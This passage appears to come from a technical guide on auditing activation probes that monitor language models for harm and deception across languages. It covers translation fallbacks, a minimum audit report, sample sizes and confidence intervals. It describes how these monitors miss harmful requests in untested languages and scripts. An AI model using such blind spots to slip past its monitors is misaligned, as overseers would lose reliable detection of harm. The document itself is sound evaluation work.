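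Translation can also change what the probe measures. Harmfulness is a property of the request, so an English translation may work just as well, but uncertainty and deception are properties of the model's processing. If a confidence probe is run on the English translation of an Urdu question, it estimates whether the model can answer correctly in English, while the user receives the Urdu answer, which may be much less reliable. Translating the model's reply as well doesn't solve this, because the model would then be reading a finished reply rather than writing one.

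Another drawback of translation is the added computation, since every message needs a translator and a second run of the monitored model. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than monitoring with a language model, because the probes reuse activations that the monitored model already produces.

To test translation as a fallback, a developer should collect harmful and harmless requests from native speakers, including mixed-language and romanised ones, and run the probe on both the originals and their English translations. Counting the harmful requests caught in only one version would show whether to run the probe on the translations alone or on both versions. Flagging a request when the probe detects harm in either version catches more harmful requests but also adds false alarms.

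### A minimum report

For each probe or feature that supports a safety conclusion, an audit report should include at least:

1. **Languages and scripts.** List each one tested, and give the share of the model's traffic in languages that nobody tested.
2. **Source of the test text.** State whether native speakers wrote it or someone translated it, and who checked the labels.
3. **Layer.** Name the layer and the languages used to choose it.
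4. **Threshold.** Give the threshold in use for each language and the data used to set it.
5. **Same-language baseline.** Put it next to the English-trained probe's AUROC on the same texts.
6. **Misses and false alarms.** Report both at the threshold in use, as counts with intervals, separately for each language and script.

For a dictionary feature, the fifth item would be the AUROC of its scores before the firing threshold is applied. The auditor should repeat the measurements after every model update.

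Sabadin and colleagues recommend a similar report for moderation systems, with the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as the headline result. They warn that some gap will appear by chance. If ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases each, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is 9.2 points. With 400 cases each, it is still 4.6 points. An auditor can test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the results among the languages many times and recalculating the gap each time. Resampling the test cases to put an interval around the gap is less reliable. In their simulations, when the true gap was 10 points, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only 64–76% of the time.

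### How many test cases an audit needs

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If a probe's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of 50 independent harmful prompts is

(1 − m)⁵⁰

If the true miss rate is 6%, the chance of seeing no misses in 50 prompts is about 4.5%. Such a result is therefore compatible with a miss rate of nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after no misses in n prompts is about 3/n, so ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 prompts with no misses.

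Sabadin and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which still work when there are no misses. These intervals are two-sided and slightly wider, and for 50 cases with no misses they put the upper limit on the miss rate at 7.1%.

| Harmful prompts in one language | 95% interval after no misses | 95% interval if the probe misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–7.1% | 4.3–21.4% |
| 200 | 0–1.9% | 6.6–14.9% |
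| 800 | 0–0.5% | 8.1–12.3% |

These numbers apply to each language and script separately, not to the whole test. Prompts built from the same template provide less evidence, because a probe that misses one will probably miss the others.

Comparing languages requires even more data. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, 75 prompts produced five unsafe responses in Tagalog and none in English. If the two languages were equally safe, a difference this large would appear about 6% of the time. The combined result for all five languages is much stronger evidence of a gap than the Tagalog result alone.

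Auditors can't easily collect enough misses from live traffic. If 1% of requests are harmful and the probe misses 31% of them, 1,000 unflagged messages will contain only about three misses. Labelled test prompts are far more efficient. False alarms are easier to measure because ordinary traffic contains many harmless messages, but measuring them still takes a large sample. A measured rate of 1% on 1,000 harmless messages has a confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%.

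### Matching the claim to the test

What an auditor may conclude depends on what the test covered.

| What the auditor tested | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|
| English prompts only | How often the probe misses harm in English |
| AUROC on translated prompts | How well it ranks translated prompts, but not how many it flags |
| Errors on translated prompts at the threshold in use | How often it misses harm in translated requests |
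| Errors on native prompts at the threshold in use | How often it misses harm in that language and script, on similar topics |

An English-only audit can support a useful statement, such as "the probe missed 5 of 200 harmful English requests at the threshold in use, and 30% of traffic is in languages we didn't test." If the probe raises no alarms on Urdu conversations, the auditor should record Urdu as "untested" rather than "no problems found."
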